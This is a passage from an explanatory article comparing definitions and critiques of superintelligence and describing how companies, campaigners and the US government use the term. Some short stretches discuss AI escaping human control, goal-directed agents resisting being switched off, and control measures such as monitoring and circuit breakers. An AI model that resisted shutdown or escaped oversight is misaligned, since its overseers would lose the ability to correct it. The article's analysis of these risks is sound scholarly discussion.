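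In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Morris and colleagues settle the first by specifying skilled adults. They leave part of the third open: whether people may use tools, including AI tools, when they compete with the machine. They think this may depend on the task. For example, a test of whether a self-driving car is safe enough should probably compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

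Morris and colleagues recommended a set of tests for the grid but did not provide one. Testers would keep adding tasks to it, so that a system could not qualify by mastering a fixed list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, found that existing tests still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. The percentiles are therefore precisely defined, but for most tasks nobody has measured them well.

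### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a guide and do not try to calculate it. They argue that because the score is continuous, they do not need to find exactly where superintelligence begins, as long as ASI is well above AGI.

Their own standard requires a system to outperform, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. The system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The group of experts is about as large as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. If it had 20,000 members and the system were ten times faster, the system would have about a year to beat 200,000 person-years of expert work.

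The comparison is with a group partly because one AI system can run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether the system is an individual or a collective. If the standard is high enough, this question doesn't matter. The humans may organise themselves in whatever way works best, including leaving the task to one person. If one brilliant poet would write better poems than any team, a machine has to write better poems than that poet to be superhuman at poetry.

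The definition includes a date because human ability rises with technology. A chemist with a computer and a good textbook can solve problems that an equally clever chemist without them can't. If the standard is simply "better than humans", a machine that meets it today may fail it in ten years without getting any worse. In the extreme case, no machine could ever exceed people, because they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

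Genewein and colleagues prevent this by fixing the technology, along with education, textbooks and the rest of the culture that people learn from. Experts in 2010 had the internet and fast computers, but not the neural networks that followed AlexNet. Genewein and colleagues also say the imagined group could not avoid this limit by spending its ten years building an ASI first. That seems a safe assumption, since the real field had not built one sixteen years after 2010.

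A fixed date means that forecasts made in different years refer to the same thing, but nobody can run the test. Experts today cannot forget what they have learned since 2010, and no one will put 20,000 of them to work on one problem for a decade for comparison. Judges would have to guess what the group would have achieved. For example, mathematicians had not found the recent AI proof about fluid flow, but we don't know whether 20,000 well-coordinated ones would have found it in ten years.

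The speed requirement also fits some tasks badly. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even an ASI would have to wait for experiments it could not simulate accurately. A medical trial that has to follow patients for ten years will take ten years, however intelligent the system running it is. Such tasks have to count as exceptions under "virtually all", and the definition sets no limit on the number of exceptions.

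Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative they call "human obsolescence", under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. In chess, Stockfish would meet this test if it gained nothing from a grandmaster's advice. The test has some appeal because it does not require a date or a particular number of experts.

They set it aside for two reasons. First, it might set a much higher bar, because people who use AI to extend their abilities could keep making useful contributions long after the machine had passed the other standard. Second, the phrase is easy to misunderstand, because even if people had no thinking left to add, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. The first reason is stronger, since the second is mainly an objection to the name. A machine that outperformed whole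 research fields could change the world completely while its users still improved its work a little.

### AI 2027's milestones

*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then improving quickly. Putting dates on these steps required defining them. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superintelligent AI researcher as an AI that is vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research, and an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

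Separate milestones are useful because a machine could reach the first and still be poor at diplomacy or law. The forecast estimated that getting from the first to the second would take about 95 years of research at an unassisted human pace, with an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million years. It also estimated that the AI researcher would get there far more quickly. The width of that range suggests that "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" was not a very definite threshold.

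In December 2025 the same team replaced "much better" with a ratio. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This sets a minimum lead, whereas the top level of the Levels of AGI grid accepts any lead over the best human. The required lead is larger for tasks where the best professionals are further ahead of ordinary ones.

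The ratio still depends on how people measure performance. Suppose the median professional scores 100 on some test and the best human scores 160. The gap is 60 points, so an ASI must score twice that gap above the best human, or 280. But someone could instead measure the gap as a multiple. The best human scores 1.6 times the median, and multiplying 160 by 1.6 twice gives a threshold of about 410. A machine that scored 300 would be superintelligent by the first method but not the second.

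The AI Futures Project also warns that its model mainly tracks how well AI can do AI research, and that its extrapolation from this to general abilities is very rough, so the definition of ASI is more exact than the method for predicting when a system will meet it.

### Ngo's time-based definition

The AI researcher Richard Ngo measures ability in units of human working time. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would beat those experts at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and making new scientific discoveries. To describe superhuman systems, Ngo adds a number of people, n. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system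 that beats eight billion people working together for a year.

That is 40,000 times as much labour as 20,000 experts could do in ten years. The comparison exaggerates the difference between Ngo's standard and that of Genewein and colleagues, because most of the eight billion people would know little about any given problem and nobody knows how to coordinate them. Still, two definitions that both compare a machine with a large group of humans can set very different standards.

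Ngo's scale lets people describe gradual progress without choosing a single moment when AGI or superintelligence arrives. But two tasks can take a person equally long and be hard for different reasons. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, but the inventor has to develop ideas that nobody has written down. A time limit can also leave out years of preparation, as when a physicist answers a difficult question in one second after a career spent thinking about the subject. And because Ngo does not fix the technology people may use, the standard would rise whenever they got better tools.

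## The view that superintelligence is not a useful concept

Some researchers reject the assumption behind all these definitions, that superintelligence is worth defining. They object to the vagueness of words like "greatly", but they also think the concept picks out the wrong property or compares machines with the wrong people, and that a more exact threshold would not fix this.

### Power instead of intelligence

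The best-known critique is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

Pictures of an intelligence explosion often arrange species along a line, with a future AI far beyond humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species this way. They also think power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. Narayanan and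 Kapoor say modern people are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They restate the worry about superintelligence as a worry that more capable systems will gain more power until people lose control of them. People could try to stop capable systems from gaining that power, or try to ensure that powerful systems never act against human interests, which is the aim of alignment research. Those who fear superintelligence mostly focus on alignment because they doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view. They would give each system only the access it needs for its job, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

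Intelligence and power are different. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an objection to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals: by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The Legg–Hutter score, which rests on a similar definition, largely avoids this problem because it compares agents in the same environment. A dictator's army is part of the environment, so an adviser who would make better use of the army counts as more intelligent despite having no power.

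We can also ask what an AI system could achieve from a given starting position. This question still makes sense after we separate intelligence from power, and anyone who plans to keep power away from a system needs the answer. So this objection applies to the later step in the argument, from great ability to loss of control, and not to the definition of superintelligence.

### People who use AI as the comparison group

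Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They argue that humans are special because they can make their tools' abilities part of their own.

They admit that this doesn't work for chess, where a player with a modern chess program can hardly do better than follow its suggestions. They say this is because chess rewards very fast calculation and few other tasks do. When a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

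Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other areas, people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

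The prediction about forecasting depends on "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly a matter of chance. Suppose the available evidence, used as well as possible, gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over many such elections, someone who always says 70 percent will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and someone who always says 60 percent will average 0.22. Even a forecaster who used the evidence as well as possible could therefore beat the second person by only 0.01.

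The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for their Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to think human forecasting is near its maximum. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was not about biology. Better polls and training improve human forecasts, and AI research may contribute to both. They claim only that expert teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost everything the data can show.

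This deals with the point about evolution, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. The best that people have managed so far isn't a physical limit, since a machine might find signs in public data that every expert had missed. If those signs justified a forecast of 95 percent instead of 70, the expected score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05.

Forecasters can test this prediction by competing with machines, but the prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some tests asked people only whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Experimenters can't ethically test whether a machine could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

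A further difficulty is that people can match any machine by copying its answers, which is why Genewein and colleagues fixed their human experts' technology at 2010. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, another forum post, interprets Narayanan as describing a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether "normal" is the right word for it. The executives would keep their formal authority, but their companies would depend on the AI's judgement. Comparing AI with people who use it also assumes that the AI is trying to help them, which people worried about superintelligence doubt.

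Still, this objection does affect the definition, since most of the definitions since 1965 don't say which tools the humans may use.

### The many-dimensions objection

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank all minds on a single scale. A machine may be better than people at arithmetic and worse at reading faces, and there is no factual basis for deciding which difference counts for more.

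Kelly's premise is right, but it doesn't follow that no mind can be ahead of another. Suppose we could rate a person and two machines from 0 to 10 on three abilities:

| | Science | Strategy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Machine B | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Whether machine B is more intelligent than the person depends on how much weight we give to persuasion. Machine A leads on every ability, so it is more intelligent than the person whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition describes a machine like A, because it requires a large lead in virtually all domains and doesn't combine them into a total. The objection is stronger against Chalmers's definition and the Legg–Hutter score, which both reduce intelligence to a single quantity.

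Having many dimensions does make the standard harder to meet. If a machine had a 90 percent chance of leading in each of 20 independent domains, it would have only a 12 percent chance of leading in all 20, but a 68 percent chance of leading in at least 18. A definition that requires superiority in "virtually all" domains is therefore much easier to satisfy than one that requires it in "all". Real abilities are probably not independent, since many draw on the same skills in reasoning and learning, and this would raise the chance of leading in all 20.

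Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of Kelly's premise. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on their book's website, they agree that intelligence is not one quantity and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they see no reason why such complications should stop AI progress near the human range.

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" AI for systems that far exceed people in some applications and fall far below them in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, takes up Schneider's criticism of the common assumption that AI will advance in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level ones, then to superintelligence. The uneven abilities of today's models support this criticism. But the criticism concerns the route to superintelligence, and a savant system could still become superintelligent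 if its weak abilities caught up.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI systems will learn to do the tasks they can't yet do. The blogger expects that they will, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing those tasks and then train the next model on the recordings. That seems plausible for routine office work, but it is less convincing for tasks such as running a country, where there are few examples to record and it may take decades to learn which decisions were good.

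### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, keep the word "superhuman" but want to drop "general". They mainly argue against the concept of AGI, but their argument would also count against any definition of superintelligence that requires generality.

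Some critics of the concept deny that human intelligence is general. Evolution made people good at things that helped them survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see. Outside that range people perform badly, but they seldom notice because they compare themselves with one another. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

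Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and entrepreneur Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain is general, they said, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

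That reply is sound, but it makes superintelligence look easier to achieve. If even the best human player is bad at chess, then human performance is a low bar that machines could far exceed. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people are near the limit in many areas, which would make superintelligence harder to achieve. The two views could both be right about different tasks, but a critic can't apply both to the same task.

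Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case for specialised systems with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm works best on every problem. For example, an algorithm that favours simple patterns will predict 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, and will be wrong if the next number is 58. They add that a machine with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem, and they conclude that an AI that predicts protein structures should not also do household chores.

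These are good arguments against a machine that would be the best at everything, but a superintelligence only has to be much better than humans at tasks people care about. A general system could predict protein shapes less accurately than AlphaFold and still do it far better than any biologist. It could also pass the problem to AlphaFold. Goldfeder and colleagues describe models that send each query to a specialised part, although they take this as evidence for specialisation.

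Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. On a checklist of tasks, a system that has mastered 900 but needs a year to learn another would score higher than one that has mastered 100 and learns a new one every day. The second system would score higher on learning speed, and would have mastered more tasks than the first after a little over two years.

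This emphasis on learning helps answer an objection that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2017, that intelligence is tied to a particular situation. A brilliant trial lawyer would lose most of their advantage in a country whose language and laws they didn't know, but would soon regain it if they could learn both in a week. Chollet later defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition the closest to theirs.

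A system that met the definition of SAI would also be close to a superintelligence. Humans can break into computers and plan wars, so a machine that could quickly learn to outdo people at any human task would raise the same worries as a superintelligence. The worries might be different if the ability were spread over many separate specialized systems.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler writes that studies of superintelligence have usually imagined a mind inside a rational agent that pursues goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent with open-ended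 goals, by contrast, keeps pursuing them indefinitely.

Suppose a company wants a new drug. One AI service searches the medical literature, another proposes molecules, a third predicts their side effects and a fourth designs the factory. Each returns its result and stops. Together they might far outperform any pharmaceutical firm, but no part of the system would have the drug's success as a goal or any reason to resist being switched off.

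In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI, but describes the whole range of services, including the ability to develop new ones. Agents would still exist as "a class of service-providing products", in Drexler's words, quoted by the EA Forum. People could build agents when they were useful, but progress would not depend on them.

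Drexler thus accepts that superintelligent ability may come and questions only whether it must belong to a single agent. Bostrom might call the drug company's services a collective superintelligence. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, the services could count as an ASI if they were equally good at virtually all other tasks. So the services model fits some definitions of superintelligence, but it weakens the argument that a superintelligence would seek resources and its own survival, since that argument is about agents with goals.

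Some critics of Bostrom's book go further and argue that a machine that ruined everything else in pursuit of one crude goal would be too foolish to count as superintelligence, because values and restraint are part of human intelligence. This argument works only if having good values is a kind of cognitive performance, but a con artist can understand what a victim cares about without caring about it too. Bostrom had also already allowed that a superintelligence might lack wisdom.

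There are two main replies to Drexler. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought that services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but that malicious people could still misuse them. For example, a service that designs medicines might also design poisons. The other reply is that people will want agents because passing results from one service to the next is tedious. Programmers already use coding agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. These fit Drexler's description of agents as products, but it is unclear how much protection a boundary gives as the tasks get longer, since even an instruction to run a company for the next ten years has a time limit.

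### Objections to explosive growth

An intelligence explosion could still happen without a single agent. In a summary of Drexler's report, Shah (2019) describes how services could automate AI research, with improvements leading to further improvements and the services surpassing human abilities before anyone had built a general agent. Other critics question this feedback loop. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Someone could agree with Reed and still think superintelligence is a clear concept.

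Some of Bostrom's critics compare intelligence with precision in engineering. Machine tools make parts more precisely than human hands can, including the parts of better machine tools, but their precision has physical limits. Prediction may have similar limits. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions adds only about ten days of useful forecasts. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine's abilities would grow without end, but not a reason to think they would stop near the human level. Weather computers face this kind of limit and still forecast far better than an unaided person.

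In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against explosive growth. They wrote that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles are external limits on building and deploying powerful systems, which an AI can't overcome by improving its own design. They called superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", but acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

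By July 2026 Narayanan was giving that exception more prominence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improvement. With that condition, the framework can't be used to show that a discontinuity won't happen. Narayanan still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". Like the original essay, this phrase puts people and their tools on the same side of the comparison.

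## How companies, campaigners and governments use the word

The word "superintelligence" has spread well beyond research, though researchers may doubt that the concept is useful. Technology companies use the word for what they hope to build, and some of their critics want to ban superintelligence. Since September 2026, the US government has used the word for AI of every kind.

### OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

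In 2023 OpenAI used the word much as Bostrom did. In May of that year its leaders wrote about systems far more capable than AGI. They thought that within ten years AI might surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. Two months later, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible for this research in 2024. By June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was using the word in much the same sense to describe the company's business, calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company".

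Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. It describes an assistant that knows its user deeply and helps with that person's own goals, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what the user does. Zuckerberg contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. "Personal" refers to who would use the system, but the letter doesn't specify which people the system would outperform, or by how much. An assistant that knew someone's diary and friends well could be useful without outperforming anyone at science.

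Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, introduced the company's term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He described it as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, has limited autonomy and is often specialised. One of his examples is "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose illness better than doctors can. Under Bostrom's definition, a system that did only this would be narrow AI, like AlphaFold. The word "humanist" also makes human control part of the definition, so a Microsoft system that escaped human control would no longer qualify. The name therefore describes what the company intends and is not evidence that it will succeed.

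A company can also describe something close to superintelligence without using the word. According to Lockwood's online notes on AI forecasts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He calls this "powerful AI", though it is much broader than Microsoft's medical system.

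### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, released the Statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

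A signatory writing in Asia Times gave the definition as AI systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This demanding standard excludes today's chatbots, whose abilities are uneven, and would exclude a machine that diagnosed every disease perfectly but did nothing else. The phrase "all humans" is as ambiguous as Bostrom's "humans".

The ban applies to development, which makes it harder to work out what it would stop in practice. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. If a regulator waited for tests to show that a model outperformed everyone at nearly everything, the developer would already have broken the ban. The regulator would therefore have to stop some projects well below the threshold, and the Statement doesn't indicate how far below. A company could also say, perhaps sincerely, that it was only building a better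 research assistant.

Supporters can answer that the Statement is not a draft law. thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that such a call need not include a particular short-term policy. According to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, wrote that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's reading fits the condition about scientific consensus but doesn't really fit the one about public support, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

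The Statement's loose wording probably helped it attract such a wide range of signatories. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, signed it although he would have written a different statement, thezvi reported. The campaign might have lost some supporters if it had set an exact threshold, but anyone who turned the Statement into law would have to choose one.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

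On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new name was "an existing term of art".

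The order uses the term in a different sense. In the full text, printed by the Hindustan Times, "Super Intelligence" means the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition doesn't compare these systems with people. A program that predicts which emails are junk would probably qualify, and so would one that recommends films, even if its recommendations were poor.

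The order justifies the new name with a short history. In its account, American scientists named the field and laid its foundations, and "seventy years later" American companies are again pushing the frontier forward. It claims that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the name came into use. That claim is doubtful, because McCarthy and his colleagues already envisioned machines that could imitate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves. Today's systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but their abilities are still narrower than that. The order also leaves out the decades in which funding and confidence collapsed, and this omission makes the new name sound more natural.

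The Hindustan Times reported that the White House also meant the new name to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71 percent of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The government was trying to make existing machines more popular with a word that the Future of Life Institute had used a year earlier to warn people about a machine that nobody has built.

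The order has had little legal effect so far. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that it changes no statute, places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties. Trump has gone further in public. In October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and in November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies might challenge it under the First Amendment. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the government can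 standardise its employees' official language but can't dictate the words of companies or journalists.

Some companies have adopted the term more or less voluntarily. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, reported that Elon Musk had promised to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI and that Zuckerberg had used the term in a call with investors. Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, called adopting the term a test of loyalty to Trump that large companies could hardly risk failing. Republican politicians have been less compliant, using the new term in only one in 12 of their online posts about AI, according to a Washington Post count cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*.

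This makes companies' statements harder to interpret. An investor who hears Zuckerberg say "super intelligence" can't tell from the word alone whether he means the assistant described in his 2025 letter, means AI in general, or is only being polite to the president.

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities the order describes. No proposal appears to have become public by 5 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because, as Arnold & Porter noted, the order doesn't say whether he must publish his proposal. Only Congress could put a new definition into law. If Congress replaced the current definition of AI with one that required impressive abilities, laws that now cover simple programs for ranking job applicants might no longer cover them.

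### A definition in a Senate bill

Exactly a year before Trump signed the order, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that defines "artificial superintelligence". An AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
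- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The required performance is lower than in almost any definition that researchers use. Most writers use "AGI" for a machine that only matches people at most tasks. The phrase about easy modification also broadens the definition, because a developer could not avoid it by leaving out a feature that a user could quickly add.

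The condition about self-modification narrows the definition. It also makes artificial superintelligence dangerous by definition, because the bill doesn't apply the term to anything safe. A machine that far outperformed every scientist, lawyer and general but could not change its own functions would not be a superintelligence under the bill, although the Future of Life Institute would want to ban its development.

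| | Junk-mail filter | Machine that only diagnoses disease, better than any doctor | Machine far better than everyone at everything, but unable to modify itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Depends on its limits and purpose |
| 2025 Statement | No | No | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No | No |
| 2026 executive order | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Companies' duties under the bill depend on computing power rather than on its definition of superintelligence, so the definition's vagueness matters less. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and other material on request. The fine for refusing, or for releasing a system without complying, would be at least $1 million a day. The department would use the definition in its advice to Congress.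 If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways of preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation.

Computing power is much easier to measure than intelligence, but the threshold would become outdated as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could get the results of a 10^26-operation training run with about a ninth of the computing power, and would be exempt. The energy secretary could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

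In March 2026, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had joined the bill's sponsors. It said that her support might help the bill in committee, but that industry opposition might still stop it. If the bill passed, the executive order would lead to some odd wording, such as a requirement that the Department of Energy advise Congress on whether "Super Intelligence" was likely to become artificial superintelligence.

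Legislators can also regulate how AI systems are built, without having to say when superintelligence has arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor could check how much of that work people were doing without deciding how intelligent the system was.

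### Whether talk of superintelligence serves the companies

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence serves the people building it. If people believe superintelligence is inevitable, its builders seem the natural people to manage it, and choices that voters could make look like technical problems. He also argues that this talk draws attention away from the harm existing systems do, for example when employers use them to monitor workers.

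Companies have an interest in how people define these terms. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call the companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" because the wording affects what observers measure and which problems a company can put off. They cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's right to benefit from OpenAI's work depended on whether AGI had arrived, so each company had a financial reason to care about the definition, whatever the technology could do.

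Someone who profits from a warning may still be right, but their interest affects how much we should learn from it. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and a company would be 90 percent likely to predict this whether or not it were true. Its prediction would not be evidence either way, so our estimate should stay at 30 percent. Now suppose an independent researcher would be 60 percent likely to predict it if it were true and 20 percent likely if it were false. That researcher's prediction should raise our estimate to about 56 percent.

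O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason to discount what Altman or Zuckerberg predicts, but not to discount arguments or measurements that other people can check. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines, for example, is equally strong or weak whoever repeats it. A company can also gain from the opposite prediction, since saying that superintelligence is far away can help it avoid regulation.

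The Statement is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because it calls on governments to prohibit what several companies say they are trying to build. O'Sullivan's supporters could reply that even a warning makes the companies' products sound powerful. That may be true, but if enthusiasm and alarm both count as signs that talk of superintelligence serves the companies, it is hard to see what anyone could say about it that would count against the argument. People can also take future and present dangers seriously at the same time. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy test for loss of control and for damage to civil liberties and labour markets.

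The argument works best against Trump's executive order. The order makes a junk-mail filter "Super Intelligence" by definition, so nobody can test whether it is, and the main remaining question is why Trump wanted that definition. The companies' plans also raise a factual question, which people can answer without approving of the plans. The signatory in Asia Times, for example, insisted that superintelligence "isn't just hype" and complained in the next sentence that "a privileged few" had made it their goal.

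## The usual history of AI: booms and winters since 1956

Most people in the field learn the history of AI as a cycle of booms and winters. Researchers promise too much, their funders lose patience, and after some years of reduced funding a new method starts the cycle again. In this account, the first AI winter ran from about 1974 to 1980, the second began around 1987, and the present boom dates from 2012. Trump's executive order instead describes the history of AI as seventy years of American progress.

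### The Dartmouth summer

McCarthy and colleagues based their 1955 proposal on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them. The seven topics they proposed to study included how to measure the size of a calculation, how machines might form abstractions, and whether creative thinking is just competent thinking with some controlled randomness. They expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one topic in one summer.

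McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to cover two months. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, explaining that his colleagues found the new field hard to grasp and would make only "a modest gamble".

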